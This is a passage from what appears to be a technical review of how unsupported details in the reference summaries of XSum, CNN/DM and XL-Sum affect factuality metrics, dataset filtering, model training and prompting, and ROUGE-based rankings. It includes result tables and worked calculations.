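*TRUE* is more useful here, because it includes the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked, and 500 of those are references. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance (out of 100) that it scores a randomly chosen consistent summary above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 50.

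| Factuality model | FRANK | Maynez and colleagues' XSum set | QAGS test set, CNN/DM summaries | QAGS test set, BART's XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large entailment classifier | 89.4 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| SummaC | 89.1 | 71.3 | 80.9 | 78.1 |
| Question answering (Q²) | 87.8 | 68.7 | 83.5 | 70.9 |
| BARTScore | 86.1 | 60.9 | 80.9 | 53.8 |
| BERTScore | 84.3 | 62.8 | 69.1 | 49.5 |
| FactCC | 76.4 | 59.4 | 76.4 | 64.9 |

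BERTScore and BARTScore look strong on FRANK and weak on XSum. Part of the reason may be that FRANK mixes the two datasets. Summaries in the XSum style are less consistent and also share fewer words with the article, so a model can do well on the mixture just by rewarding copied words. On XSum alone that helps much less, and on BART's XSum summaries BERTScore did no better than a coin flip. Yuan and colleagues' own results have the same pattern. Their best version had a correlation of 0.735 with people's judgements on CNN/DM and 0.184 on XSum. (*TRUE* used a different version of BARTScore, so the exact figures are not comparable.)

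Some of the models' apparent errors are errors in the labels. *TRUE* reviews 80 cases in which the three best models all disagreed with the label, and finds that the label was wrong in 35.

To get enough training examples for FactCC and similar classifiers, their developers used references as examples of consistent summaries and made inconsistent ones by swapping names, numbers or pronouns. For example, a reference about Apple's new iPad becomes a false summary about the iPhone. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, note that this approach treats the references as factual. On XSum, most of those "consistent" examples would be mislabelled, and a classifier trained on them would learn to accept content it should flag.

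Classifiers that Goyal and Durrett trained on artificial errors did almost no better than chance on XSum, with balanced accuracy between 50.9% and 54.2%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries, so guessing gets 50%.) They then trained DAE on 2,000 of the 2,500 summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, and it reached 78.7% on the other 500. The 2,500 summaries include the references, so this version probably learned from human judgements of some of them. On CNN/DM, the best classifier trained this way reached only 55.9%.

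DAE is probably the most trustworthy of Guo and colleagues' three models for scoring XSum references. The choice is harder for CNN/DM, because BARTScore had the highest correlation on the CNN/DM part of FRANK but is also the one with a built-in preference for CNN/DM references.

### Three models on three datasets

Guo and colleagues ran all three models on the reference summaries in CNN/DM, XSum and the English part of XL-Sum. They published the results as box plots without numerical values, so only the ranking is clear. CNN/DM scored highest on all three models, by a wide margin.

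They attribute the gap to CNN/DM's references staying closer to the article's wording, and warn that it does not make CNN/DM the better dataset for abstractive summarisation. Copying must explain part of the gap, given how the models work. It can't explain all of it, because reading the references and searching for missing names both turned up far fewer unsupported statements in CNN/DM. The ranking is probably right, but the size of the gap can't be converted into a difference in error rates.

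The change from XSum to XL-Sum made little difference to the scores. Guo and colleagues call the improvement not significant, though they report no statistical test for it. Hasan and colleagues' annotators found unsupported information in 37.37% of the English XL-Sum references they reviewed, well below any of the manual figures for XSum. The audits used different rules, so the two datasets may be closer than those percentages suggest. But models whose scores depend mostly on shared wording could also fail to detect a real improvement, since the XL-Sum references are just as abstractive as XSum's.

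Guo and colleagues also read the lowest-scoring references from each dataset and confirmed that they were inconsistent. Their CNN/DM example is, in full, "Bachelorette spoiler alert." In their XL-Sum example, the reference says that First Milk may cut 30 jobs across two creameries in the Lake District and Pembrokeshire. The article mentions 10 posts in Haverfordwest and 20 in Aspatria, Cumbria, which add up to 30. But it doesn't include the company's name or its products, and a reader needs some knowledge of geography to connect the towns to the regions.

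Their XSum example, the reference about Katie Archibald's omnium gold, shows how the methods differ. The name test would accept "Katie Archibald", because the document has her surname, and would flag Paris. It would probably ignore the omnium, because the software may not pick out an event as a name. DAE could flag the link between "won" and the omnium gold and, separately, the link to Paris, while accepting that this was her second title in two nights. BERTScore would find a fairly good match for most of the words, since the document is also about cycling titles.

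Reading the lowest-scoring references shows that the models gave some bad references low scores, but not how many other bad ones received middling or high scores. Guo and colleagues did no further human evaluation, which they list as a limitation.

### The SummFC filter

Guo and colleagues used the scores to build SummFC, a filtered version of the three datasets. From each dataset, they removed any training pair that scored in the bottom 25% on at least one of the three models.

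| Dataset | Training pairs | Pairs kept | Share kept | Removed by one model alone (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 287,113 | 153,666 | 53.5% | 18% |
| XSum | 204,045 | 118,427 | 58.0% | 9% |
| XL-Sum (English) | 306,522 | 161,200 | 52.6% | 20% |

The share of pairs kept depends on how much the models agree. If their scores were unrelated, 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42.2% of the pairs would be kept. If all three put the same pairs in the bottom quarter, 75% would be. The actual share is about a third of the way from 42.2% to 75% for CNN/DM and XL-Sum, and about halfway for XSum. This overlap is moderate, though Guo and colleagues describe it as high.

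The last column follows from the same numbers. Each of the three models rejected 25% of the pairs, so their rejections add up to 75% of the dataset. In CNN/DM, these rejections fell on 46.5% of the pairs. Two rejections for each of those pairs would add up to 93%, 18 points more than the actual total, so at least 18% of all CNN/DM pairs were rejected by only one model. That is more than a third of the pairs the filter removed from CNN/DM.

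Even if the three models agreed, they could all be wrong because of a shared bias. They tend to give copied text high scores, so they may all give a reference a low score only because it is freely worded.

The 25% cut-off is also relative, so it removes a quarter of the pairs on each model whether the dataset has many inconsistent references or none. The share that SummFC dropped is therefore not an estimate of how many references are inconsistent. Guo and colleagues chose 25% as a compromise between two scores of models trained on the filtered XL-Sum data, not by counting errors.

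Compared with the manual audits, the filter removed too few pairs from XSum and too many from CNN/DM. Maynez and colleagues found 76.9% of XSum references inconsistent, but the filter removed only 42.0% of the pairs. Even if every removed pair was inconsistent, another 34.9% of the dataset was inconsistent and stayed, which is 60% of what remains. For CNN/DM, the highest audit estimate that counted only inconsistency is 30%. If that is right, at least a third of the pairs removed were consistent.

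SummFC probably contains a smaller share of inconsistent references than the original datasets, but treating it as clean would be a mistake, particularly for XSum.

### Language models as judges

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced these specialised models with general language models prompted to check summaries. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a short prompt that defined hallucination as information the article does not support. The models had to give a reason and the shortest exact phrase at fault. This resembles the word-by-word annotation of XSum, but the judge marks only the first unsupported phrase it finds, so its output can't show how much of a summary lacks support.

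*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) is among the few papers to run a factuality model on reference summaries. Gilhuly and Shahzad used GPT-3.5-Turbo in two ways on 6,370 English articles of 100 to 400 words from the XL-Sum test set.

In the question method, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote yes-or-no questions from the summary, then answered them once from the summary and once from the article. The score is the share of questions that got the same answer both times, including "unknown". In the fact method, the model listed the separate facts in the summary and labelled each one true or false according to the article. The score is the share labelled true.

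They also tested the judge by having it check the facts from each summary against that summary, where a perfect judge would accept every fact. They similarly tested the questions by comparing the answers from the summary with an answer key.

| Summaries | Question score | Fact score | Check on the judge (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL-Sum references | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.939 |
| TextRank (two copied sentences) | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.888 |
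| BART | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.867 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.806 | 0.899 | 0.931 |

The references scored far below all seven summarisation methods, whose scores ranged from 0.788 to 0.831 on questions and from 0.854 to 0.899 on facts. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have favoured its own summaries, but that doesn't explain the large gap between the references and TextRank, an algorithm that only copies sentences.

TextRank copies sentences from the article, so almost all of their facts should be supported. The judge rejected 12% of them, which gives a rough estimate of how often it wrongly rejects supported facts. If it made this error at the same rate on the references, and wrongly accepted no facts, the true score of the references would be about 0.686 ÷ 0.879 = 0.78. Using the references' own check of 0.939 gives 0.73. Both estimates imply that the article does not support roughly a quarter of the facts in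 these references. At least that share of the references must contain an unsupported fact, which is consistent with the 37.37% that Hasan and colleagues' annotators found.

The selection of articles probably makes the references look more consistent than they are. Gilhuly and Shahzad left out 114 articles shorter than 100 words, many of them routine police reports, because they noticed that references for such articles very often contained extra information. They used the model through Microsoft, whose content filter also blocked some stories about violent crime, and the averages exclude the affected evaluations.

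For CNN/DM, the closest equivalent is a 2026 check by Zhang and colleagues. Five open-weight models all rejected at least one sentence in 14% of the references. Much other recent work instead uses the old annotations to test the judge. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, includes 1,250 XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues' study in its tests. The model classifies each summary as directly supported by the article or not, and its score is the share of answers that match the labels.

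Accuracy on the 1,250 summaries is a poor test of a judge. The majority vote in *TRUE* labels only 10.2% of the 2,500 summaries as consistent. If the 1,250 have a similar mix, a program that called every summary inconsistent would score about 90%. Nahum and colleagues estimated that at least 11.6% of the majority-vote labels are wrong, so a judge that made no mistakes would score at most about 88%.

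### Scores that do not test support from the article

Two more recent results give human-written references high scores, and neither contradicts the low scores above.

Liu and colleagues used four automatic checkers that split a summary into separate claims and look for evidence in outside sources. The human summaries in their five datasets scored on average 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' summaries. They argue that checking against the source document alone is unfair to human writers, who more often add outside information on purpose as context, while models more often make it up.

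That is a reasonable objection if the question is whether a summary misleads its readers. But a checker of this kind measures whether a summary is true, not whether the source article supports it. For XSum, it would also tend to find the original BBC page, which includes the first sentence that XSum removes from the article and uses as the reference, so it would confirm nearly every reference.

*A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues, 2026) scored references from XSum, XL-Sum and CNN/DM. Its software extracts subject-verb-object relations from the article, the reference and the summary under test, then compares the three sets. The references scored 0.92 on XSum and XL-Sum combined and 0.96 on CNN/DM, while the best system scored 0.72 and 0.77.

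The formula guarantees something like this result, because the reference is part of it. One of its terms rewards relations that the summary shares with the reference:

PH = 2 × |R ∩ G| ÷ (|R| + |G|)

When the scored summary is the reference itself, R and G are the same set and PH is 1, its maximum. Another term, NH, penalises relations that appear in neither the article nor the reference, so it is always zero for a reference.

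Under the full formula, a reference whose relations were all missing from the article would still score at least 1.125 before the final rescaling, whereas a system summary whose relations all came from the article, but which shared none with the reference, could score at most 0.75. Katwe and colleagues present the reference's score as an upper limit for systems to aim at, which assumes that the reference is right.

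## Training and prompting models with inconsistent references

Training a summarisation model on reference summaries treats those references as correct. Most XSum references contain details that their source documents lack, so training on them should teach a model to add guessed details to its own summaries. Researchers have tested this by removing or altering the inconsistent references and checking the summaries that the model then produces.

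### Why the training loss rewards guesses

King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, use an XSum reference about a football transfer to illustrate the problem. The reference says that Cheltenham Town signed the Hibernian striker Brian Graham on a free transfer, but the source document doesn't mention his first name, his position or the lack of a fee. A BART model trained on XSum wrote an almost identical sentence but got all three details wrong, calling him "midfielder Scott Graham" and saying he was joining on loan.

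King and colleagues looked at 43 XSum summaries of player signings. All of them gave the player's full name and 88% gave his position, so only about 12% left the position out. Under a simplifying assumption, they show that the most probable summary includes a detail whenever

P(best guess at the detail) > P(the summary leaves the detail out)

For example, suppose a model gives "midfielder" a probability of 0.3. This is more than 0.12, so the most probable summary says "midfielder", although the guess is more likely to be wrong than right under the model's own probabilities.

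For each word in the reference, the training loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives that word. This loss has no upper limit. If the reference says "striker" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6. If the model gave it 0.001, because nothing in the document suggests it, the loss is 6.9. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that a model must therefore give some probability to every reference it might be trained on, including those with invented or unsupported facts.

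Of 300 Gigaword headlines classified by hand, 35% contained facts missing from the source sentence. One says that a Microsoft upgrade becomes available on Thursday, but the sentence mentions no day. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the others. Training can therefore reduce a model's total loss a lot by making it better at guessing such facts.

Model-written summaries fit this account. King and colleagues found that BART named the most common playing positions even more often than the training references did, as we would expect if it defaulted to the most likely answer. Matsumaru and colleagues describe a system that was given an August article reporting that a tax credit would expire "this fall" and generated a headline about home sales in November.

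The account also predicts less guessing on CNN/DM. King and colleagues checked 20 references each from XSum and CNN/DM and found that the source document did not directly support 17.8% of the words in the XSum references, compared with 1.6% in CNN/DM. In line with this, Goyal and Durrett found that models trained on CNN/DM rarely added outside content.

### Filtering out inconsistent pairs

These patterns are only indirect evidence, because the two datasets differ in many ways. Cao and colleagues ran a better test, which changed the share of bad references and kept everything else the same. They divided the XSum training set into about 50,000 clean pairs and 150,000 noisy ones, whose references contained an entity missing from the source document. With the size of the training set fixed, models trained on noisier data wrote fewer true entities, but their ROUGE scores seemed to rise. This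 is good evidence that the references cause some of the problem, though a classifier rather than a person decided which entities were true.

Matsumaru and colleagues trained a classifier on their own annotations to recognise headlines that the source sentence does not support. It agreed with people on 91.7% of 179 test examples. They used it to remove 29% of the Gigaword training pairs, then had a model write new headlines for the discarded sentences, which brought the training set back to 3.8 million pairs.

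One person then judged 109 headlines from each version of the model. The share of truthful headlines rose from 77.1% to 85.3%, while ROUGE-1 hardly changed (from 35.80 to 35.85). In one case, the original model wrote that militants had killed five people "in Kashmir", when the killings took place in southern Egypt. The new model left out the location.

The gain was nine headlines out of 109. If the two sets of judgements are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, slightly more than the gain. On Japanese headlines, the gain was only three out of 109, and ROUGE-1 fell from 48.08 to 45.62. The filter had removed about half of the Japanese training pairs, which may have been too many.

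Nan and colleagues trained BART-large on the full XSum dataset and on a version without the third of pairs whose reference summaries contained names missing from the source document. With the filtered data, the share of names in the model's summaries that also appeared in the source document rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.6 to 45.4.

They tested both models only on articles whose references had passed the same filter, which excluded about a third of the test set. A model is probably most likely to invent names on the excluded articles, so the test may understate both the original problem and the benefit of filtering. The test also covers only names.

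The most drastic filter comes from *The GEM Benchmark* (Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues, 2021), a collection of text-generation tasks. According to Guo and colleagues, the filter used a BERT classifier trained on 500 of the XSum pairs that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. It kept only about 23,000 of the 204,000 training pairs (11%), close to the share of the annotated summaries classed as consistent by majority vote.

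Guo and colleagues point out that the benefit of the GEM filter is unknown because nobody compared models trained on the original and filtered versions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test of many models, nevertheless uses the filtered XSum.

Filtering is an even bigger problem in languages with little data. *mFACE* (2022) applied an entailment classifier to XL-Sum and found that the articles supported fewer than half of the training summaries in all but three languages. In Scottish Gaelic, filtering would leave 557 of 1,313 article-summary pairs.

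### What SummFC gained

In the most systematic comparison, Guo and colleagues trained BART-base, a smaller version of BART, on the full training set, the SummFC selection (which removes pairs that score badly on any of three factuality models) and a random subset of the same size as the selection. The random subset controls for the effect of training on less data.

| Dataset | Training set | BERTScore | BARTScore | DAE | ROUGE-2 |
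|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Full | 0.8944 | −2.452 | 0.4201 | 21.78 |
| XSum | Random subset | 0.8973 | −2.386 | 0.4134 | 20.27 |
| XSum | SummFC | 0.8982 | −2.383 | 0.4473 | 21.50 |
| XL-Sum | Full | 0.8961 | −2.594 | 0.4695 | 20.99 |
| XL-Sum | Random subset | 0.8979 | −2.537 | 0.4612 | 19.63 |
| XL-Sum | SummFC | 0.8989 | −2.501 | 0.5120 | 20.78 |
| CNN/DM | Full | 0.9346 | −2.577 | 0.9001 | 23.77 |
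| CNN/DM | Random subset | 0.9332 | −2.662 | 0.9046 | 22.80 |
| CNN/DM | SummFC | 0.9364 | −2.600 | 0.9073 | 23.67 |

On XSum, SummFC raised the DAE score from 0.4201 to 0.4473. ROUGE-2 fell by only 0.28 points, and training used 42% fewer pairs. Guo and colleagues conclude that SummFC gives better results on nearly all aspects of quality.

This evaluation is too generous because the same three models, BERTScore, BARTScore and DAE, selected the training pairs and scored the resulting summaries. A model trained on pairs that DAE scores highly will tend to write summaries that DAE scores highly, even where DAE is wrong. No human judges checked the summaries.

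They used two other measures, but neither is conclusive. ROUGE-2 fell slightly on all three datasets. BLANC, which measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in missing words of the article, rose only from 0.07316 to 0.07378 for XSum and fell for CNN/DM.

A random subset of the training data beat the full set in five of the nine comparisons on factuality models. On XSum, it achieved nearly all of SummFC's improvement in BARTScore, which went from −2.452 to −2.386 with a random subset and to −2.383 with SummFC. Guo and colleagues take the random subset's results as further proof that too much erroneous data harms consistency, but random sampling should not change the share of bad references.

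A more likely explanation is that the model trained on less data. BART is pretrained to reconstruct text, so training it for less time on XSum may leave it closer to copying the article, which raises BERTScore and BARTScore. This would fit a 2022 finding, reported in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), that longer training on noisy datasets makes summaries less consistent.

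The DAE result is more convincing for XSum and XL-Sum, where the random subset did worse than the full set and SummFC did better than both. The filter therefore probably helps on those two datasets, though only human judges could establish how much.

### Ignoring part of the training signal

Filtering discards a whole article-summary pair because of one inconsistent detail. A less drastic option is to keep the data and change what the model learns from it.

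In loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto first train a model normally on all the examples. They then continue training but skip any example whose loss is in the highest share of the last 10,000 losses, which they set at 60% for Gigaword. The method needs no factuality model because they found that headlines with new facts tend to have high losses.

To write a headline, the truncated model produces many candidates and picks one at random from the most probable tenth. Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. These headlines scored 3.79 on average, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for a normally trained model that used beam search, a standard way of finding a highly probable sentence. The selection step made the truncated model's headlines less varied, lowering their score on a measure of diversity from 0.88 to 0.12.

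The result on XSum was weaker. Goyal and Durrett compared loss truncation with their own method, which masks individual words. They ran DAE on the XSum training references to find unsupported words, then changed the loss to

loss = −Σ Mₜ × log P(wₜ | earlier words, D)

where Mₜ is 0 if DAE judged word t unsupported and 1 otherwise. In the Mill Road reference, for example, the model would still learn from "two men" but would get no reward for predicting "Ashford" or "bats".

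Each of the three models compared started from a BART model already trained on XSum and was then trained further on 50,000 examples. Seven crowd workers judged whether each model's summaries of 50 articles were factual.

| Further training | Words DAE judged unsupported | Summaries with such a word | Crowd workers' "factual" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1% |
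| Masking | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5% |

As in SummFC, DAE both chose the words to mask and scored the results, but here people also judged the summaries, and their verdicts also suggest an improvement. The size of the gain is uncertain with only 50 articles, and more than half of the verdicts on the masked model were still "not factual". The model had already learned XSum's patterns at the start, which may have limited the improvement.

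Loss truncation probably did little because unsupported content is normal in XSum. If most references contain it, a high loss no longer distinguishes the bad ones.

Guo and colleagues object to masking because the masked word drops out of the loss but stays in the text that the transformer reads when it predicts the next word. They prefer to remove the whole pair. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) instead repairs the reference by removing or replacing entities that do not match the document. This keeps the pair for training, but the more aggressive edits can leave ungrammatical sentences.

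### Five examples in a prompt

Large language models can pick up the same habit from references in the prompt, without being trained on them. Zhang and colleagues (2023) had models summarise articles with no examples, then with five articles and their references in the prompt. The table gives the crowd workers' faithfulness scores for the summaries. The three Instruct models were trained to follow instructions, unlike the two GPT-3 models.

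| Model | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples | CNN/DM, no examples | CNN/DM, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Instruct Curie | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Instruct Ada | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion parameters) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

The XSum examples made Instruct Davinci better at writing a smooth BBC-style opening sentence, raising its coherence score from 4.41 to 4.83, but they lowered its faithfulness score by 0.20 points. All five models became less faithful, though the smaller GPT-3 barely changed.

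Examples do not seem to be harmful in general. On CNN/DM, adding them lowered the Instruct models' scores by at most 0.04 and greatly improved those of the two GPT-3 models, which often ignored the instruction without examples.

The drop on XSum may be larger than typical references would cause. The example articles were all short, and Gilhuly and Shahzad noticed that references for very short BBC articles often contain extra information. The study also compared a prompt containing five original references only with a prompt containing no examples. Testing a prompt with five corrected references would separate the effect of the unsupported details from the effect of asking for a single, dense sentence in the BBC's style.

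### Models trained on XSum and the FIB benchmark

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* also reports how language models did on FIB, the benchmark for which Tam and colleagues corrected references. A model is right if it gives the consistent reference a higher score than an inconsistent summary written by a summarisation system. The score for a summary of T tokens is

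(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ | earlier words, D) − (1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ | earlier words)

The second part subtracts how likely the summary would be without the document, so a model gets no credit for preferring a sentence only because it sounds like news.

Tam and colleagues tested 23 models of 1 to 176 billion parameters. On XSum, the models generally scored the consistent summaries higher than the inconsistent ones. BLOOM, the largest, did so 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The T0 and FLAN-T5 families, which were trained on many tasks including XSum and CNN/DM, did worse than the families that were not.

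Tam and colleagues say that this "could be because" the XSum references in the training data were often inconsistent. They are right to be cautious, because T0 and FLAN-T5 also differ from most of the other models in design and in the rest of their training. T5-LM-Adapt, one of the other families, has the same basic design as these two, which makes the explanation more plausible but does not show that XSum is the cause.

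The inconsistent summaries also came from systems trained on XSum, so T0 and FLAN-T5 may have scored them highly because they had learned the same style, whether or not they had learned to accept unsupported facts. Still, T0 preferred the corrected version of an inconsistent XSum reference to the original about 80% of the time, as did BLOOM.

Models had a different weakness on CNN/DM, where they strongly preferred any summary copied word for word from the article. As a result, BLOOM chose the consistent reference over an inconsistent copied summary only 9.6% of the time. Models had this preference whether or not they had trained on CNN/DM references.

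### Errors that the references don't explain

Summaries from the four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested contained intrinsic errors more than twice as often as the references did, so imitation of the references alone does not explain the systems' mistakes. Intrinsic errors, such as confusing who did what, usually come from a failure to interpret or combine the document's own facts, which cleaning the references would not necessarily fix.

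Goyal and Durrett found a similar mixture of errors in BART, a stronger model. They classed 60% of the errors in 100 of its summaries of XSum articles as extrinsic and 40% as intrinsic. They blame many of the intrinsic errors on the style of XSum references, which trains models to combine information from distant parts of an article. The training data may therefore contribute to intrinsic errors too, through heavily rewritten references rather than unsupported facts.

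On CNN/DM, where references are much more consistent, most errors were intrinsic. One summary said that two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there.

Bad references made models add more unsupported content in the experiments above, but weaker models also add it when given no references. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored only 0.80 on XSum, partly because of failures to follow the instruction. More recently, Huang and colleagues prompted four small open-weight models to summarise XSum articles. Their judge, GPT-4o, found unsupported content in 70% of the summaries by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 25% of those by one with 8 billion.

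### What has replaced the references

Instead of cleaning the references, some researchers control the model as it writes. King and colleagues' method, Pinocchio, blocks a word if signals inside the model suggest that the document does not support it, then steps back and tries another. If it can't find a supported summary, it produces none. On XSum, people rated 42.2% of Pinocchio's summaries fully consistent, compared with 28.7% of BART's, but Pinocchio produced only 211 summaries to BART's 282. That is about 89 fully consistent summaries instead of 81, so much of the improvement came from producing no summary for some documents.

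By 2025, researchers could also replace the references altogether. Huang and colleagues kept the source documents from XSum, CNN/DM and a dialogue dataset, but had four language models write new summaries because people generally prefer model-written summaries to the references. GPT-4o then marked any unsupported phrases, producing 111,897 labelled summaries for training.

They then trained models to imitate the summaries with no marked phrases and to avoid the marked phrases in the others. The most effective of their three methods was unlikelihood training, which uses a different loss for each marked word:

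loss = −log(1 − P(word))

This loss falls as the word becomes less probable, so unlikelihood training pushes the model away from unsupported words, whereas masking only stops rewarding them. Unlikelihood training can also target intrinsic errors. In one dialogue, Pam asks Robert to collect balloons and he asks her to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on the clean summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address, while the model with unlikelihood training correctly wrote that he requested it.

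All three methods did better than training on the clean summaries alone, according to automatic measures. One of those measures uses GPT-4o, which had also labelled the training data, so part of this evidence is circular in the same way as SummFC. The other two, AlignScore and BARTScore, do not depend on GPT-4o, but the study did not rely on human ratings.

The leading models of 2026 don't need a summarisation dataset to summarise news. In the comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, all five models worked from written instructions. Old references can still do harm if they appear as examples in the prompt or were in the model's instruction-tuning data, as they were for T0 and FLAN-T5.

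## How inconsistent references affect scores and rankings

ROUGE and similar metrics measure how similar a summary is to the reference, so the score rises when the summary repeats the reference's details, including any that the source document doesn't support. A system can therefore lose points because of scraped references even if it never trained on them.

### Two summaries of the Mill Road story

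In the invented example, the source document reports that "it" happened on Mill Road in the town on Sunday and that two men went to hospital. The reference is "Two men have been attacked in Ashford by a gang armed with bats." Suppose two systems summarise the document:

- One writes "Two men have been taken to hospital after an incident on Mill Road", which the document supports.
- The other writes "Two men have been stabbed in Belfast by a gang armed with knives", which is mostly invented.

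The reference and both summaries have 13 words each, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the number of shared words divided by 13.

| | Supported summary | Invented summary |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | two, men, have, been | two, men, have, been, in, by, a, gang, armed, with |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 4 ÷ 13 = 0.31 | 10 ÷ 13 = 0.77 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 | 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 4 ÷ 13 = 0.31 | 10 ÷ 13 = 0.77 |

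The invented summary gets the town, the weapon and the type of attack wrong, but each mistake produces only one word that doesn't match the reference. The supported summary has nine unmatched words because it mentions the hospital and the road, which the reference leaves out. ROUGE doesn't compare summaries with the source document, so a false word lowers the score as much as a true one that the reference omits.

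Now suppose the reference were "Two men have been taken to hospital". The supported summary contains all seven of its words, so its F1 is 2 × 7 ÷ (13 + 7) = 0.70. The invented summary contains four of them, so its F1 is 2 × 4 ÷ (13 + 7) = 0.40, and changing only the reference has reversed the ranking.

Real references are often less extreme. Maynez and colleagues report ROUGE scores for summaries of the Zac Goldsmith article, whose reference has one unsupported word out of 16, the year "2016". BertS2S's fully supported summary gets the highest ROUGE-1 score, 66.7 out of 100. PTGen's false claim that a UKIP leader named Nigel Goldsmith had been elected mayor still gets 45.7. The GPT model's summary about the non-existent Zac Goldwin gets 42.4, and about six of those points come from the unsupported "2016", which matches the reference.

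One unsupported word in a reference has little effect on scores, but the effect grows with the share of unsupported words. In XSum, annotators marked about 37% of the average reference as extrinsic. A summary consisting of exactly the other 63% would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.63, for an F1 of about 77 out of 100. The best system in the 2020 study averaged 38, well below the limit set by the unsupported words. The bigger problem is that a system can gain points by guessing what a BBC journalist would have written.

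### How well the metrics ranked real systems

The four systems whose summaries Maynez and colleagues annotated provide a small test of whether more consistent systems get higher ROUGE scores. The last column gives the share of summaries in which the three annotators did not all mark the same kind of unsupported content.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Summaries counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 38.42 | 26.9% |
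| TranS2S | 32.28 | 20.7% |
| TConvS2S | 30.89 | 21.5% |
| PTGen | 30.01 | 24.7% |

Both columns rank BertS2S first, but they put the other three systems in opposite orders. That reversal means little, because the differences in ROUGE between those three were not statistically significant. ROUGE was useful for identifying the one system that was clearly better, but not for ranking the others.

The 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues has many more systems, with up to 18 on each dataset. The researchers compared the ranking by each metric with the ranking by human raters, using Kendall's tau:

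τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table includes three reference-based metrics besides ROUGE-L. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. BERTScore here compares the summary with the reference instead of the article. BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings to score how similar two texts are.

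| Human rating | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CNN/DM coherence | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| CNN/DM relevance | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| XSum faithfulness | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| XSum coherence | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| XSum relevance | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

On CNN/DM, the system with the higher ROUGE-L score was also the one raters judged more faithful in roughly 77% of pairs. On XSum, this was true of only about 37% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

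It would be going too far to conclude that ROUGE-L reliably ranks unfaithful systems higher on XSum. If two rankings of n systems are unrelated, tau still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(2 × (2n + 5) ÷ (9n × (n − 1)))

If ROUGE-L and faithfulness were unrelated, their correlation across the 17 systems on XSum would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The observed −0.27 is only one and a half standard deviations below zero, so it is safer to conclude that ROUGE-L was not a reliable guide to faithfulness on XSum. The correlation of 0.54 on CNN/DM is about three standard deviations above zero, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

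Metrics that compare meanings did no better than ROUGE on XSum faithfulness, except for BLEURT, which was close to zero. We would expect this if the reference is at fault, because a better metric would still give a summary a higher score for matching a reference about Ashford and bats.

Zhang and colleagues point out that metrics agreed best with raters on the qualities for which the references were rated well. In the table, XSum references were rated more coherent than CNN/DM references, but less faithful and less relevant. All four metrics correlated better with raters on XSum for coherence, and on CNN/DM for faithfulness and relevance. But the two datasets also differ in summary length and style, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that reference quality is the cause.

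ROUGE also overrated the two fine-tuned systems, Pegasus and BRIO, on CNN/DM, where most references are consistent. It scored them above the large language models, although raters found several of the language models more relevant. Fine-tuned systems have learned the style of the highlights, which raises their ROUGE scores because the metric counts shared words. Among the language models, a ROUGE-L lead of more than 0.05 usually did match a better human rating.

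### When better support lowers the score

If references contain unsupported details, making a system more consistent should sometimes lower its ROUGE score. In an early experiment of this kind, Maynez and colleagues used an entailment classifier to choose the best-supported of four systems' summaries for each of their 500 articles. The table compares these choices with using BertS2S every time.

| How the summary was chosen | ROUGE-1 | Faithful summaries |
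|---|---|---|
| Always BertS2S | 38.42 | 26.9% |
| Entailment classifier | 35.93 | 31.5% |
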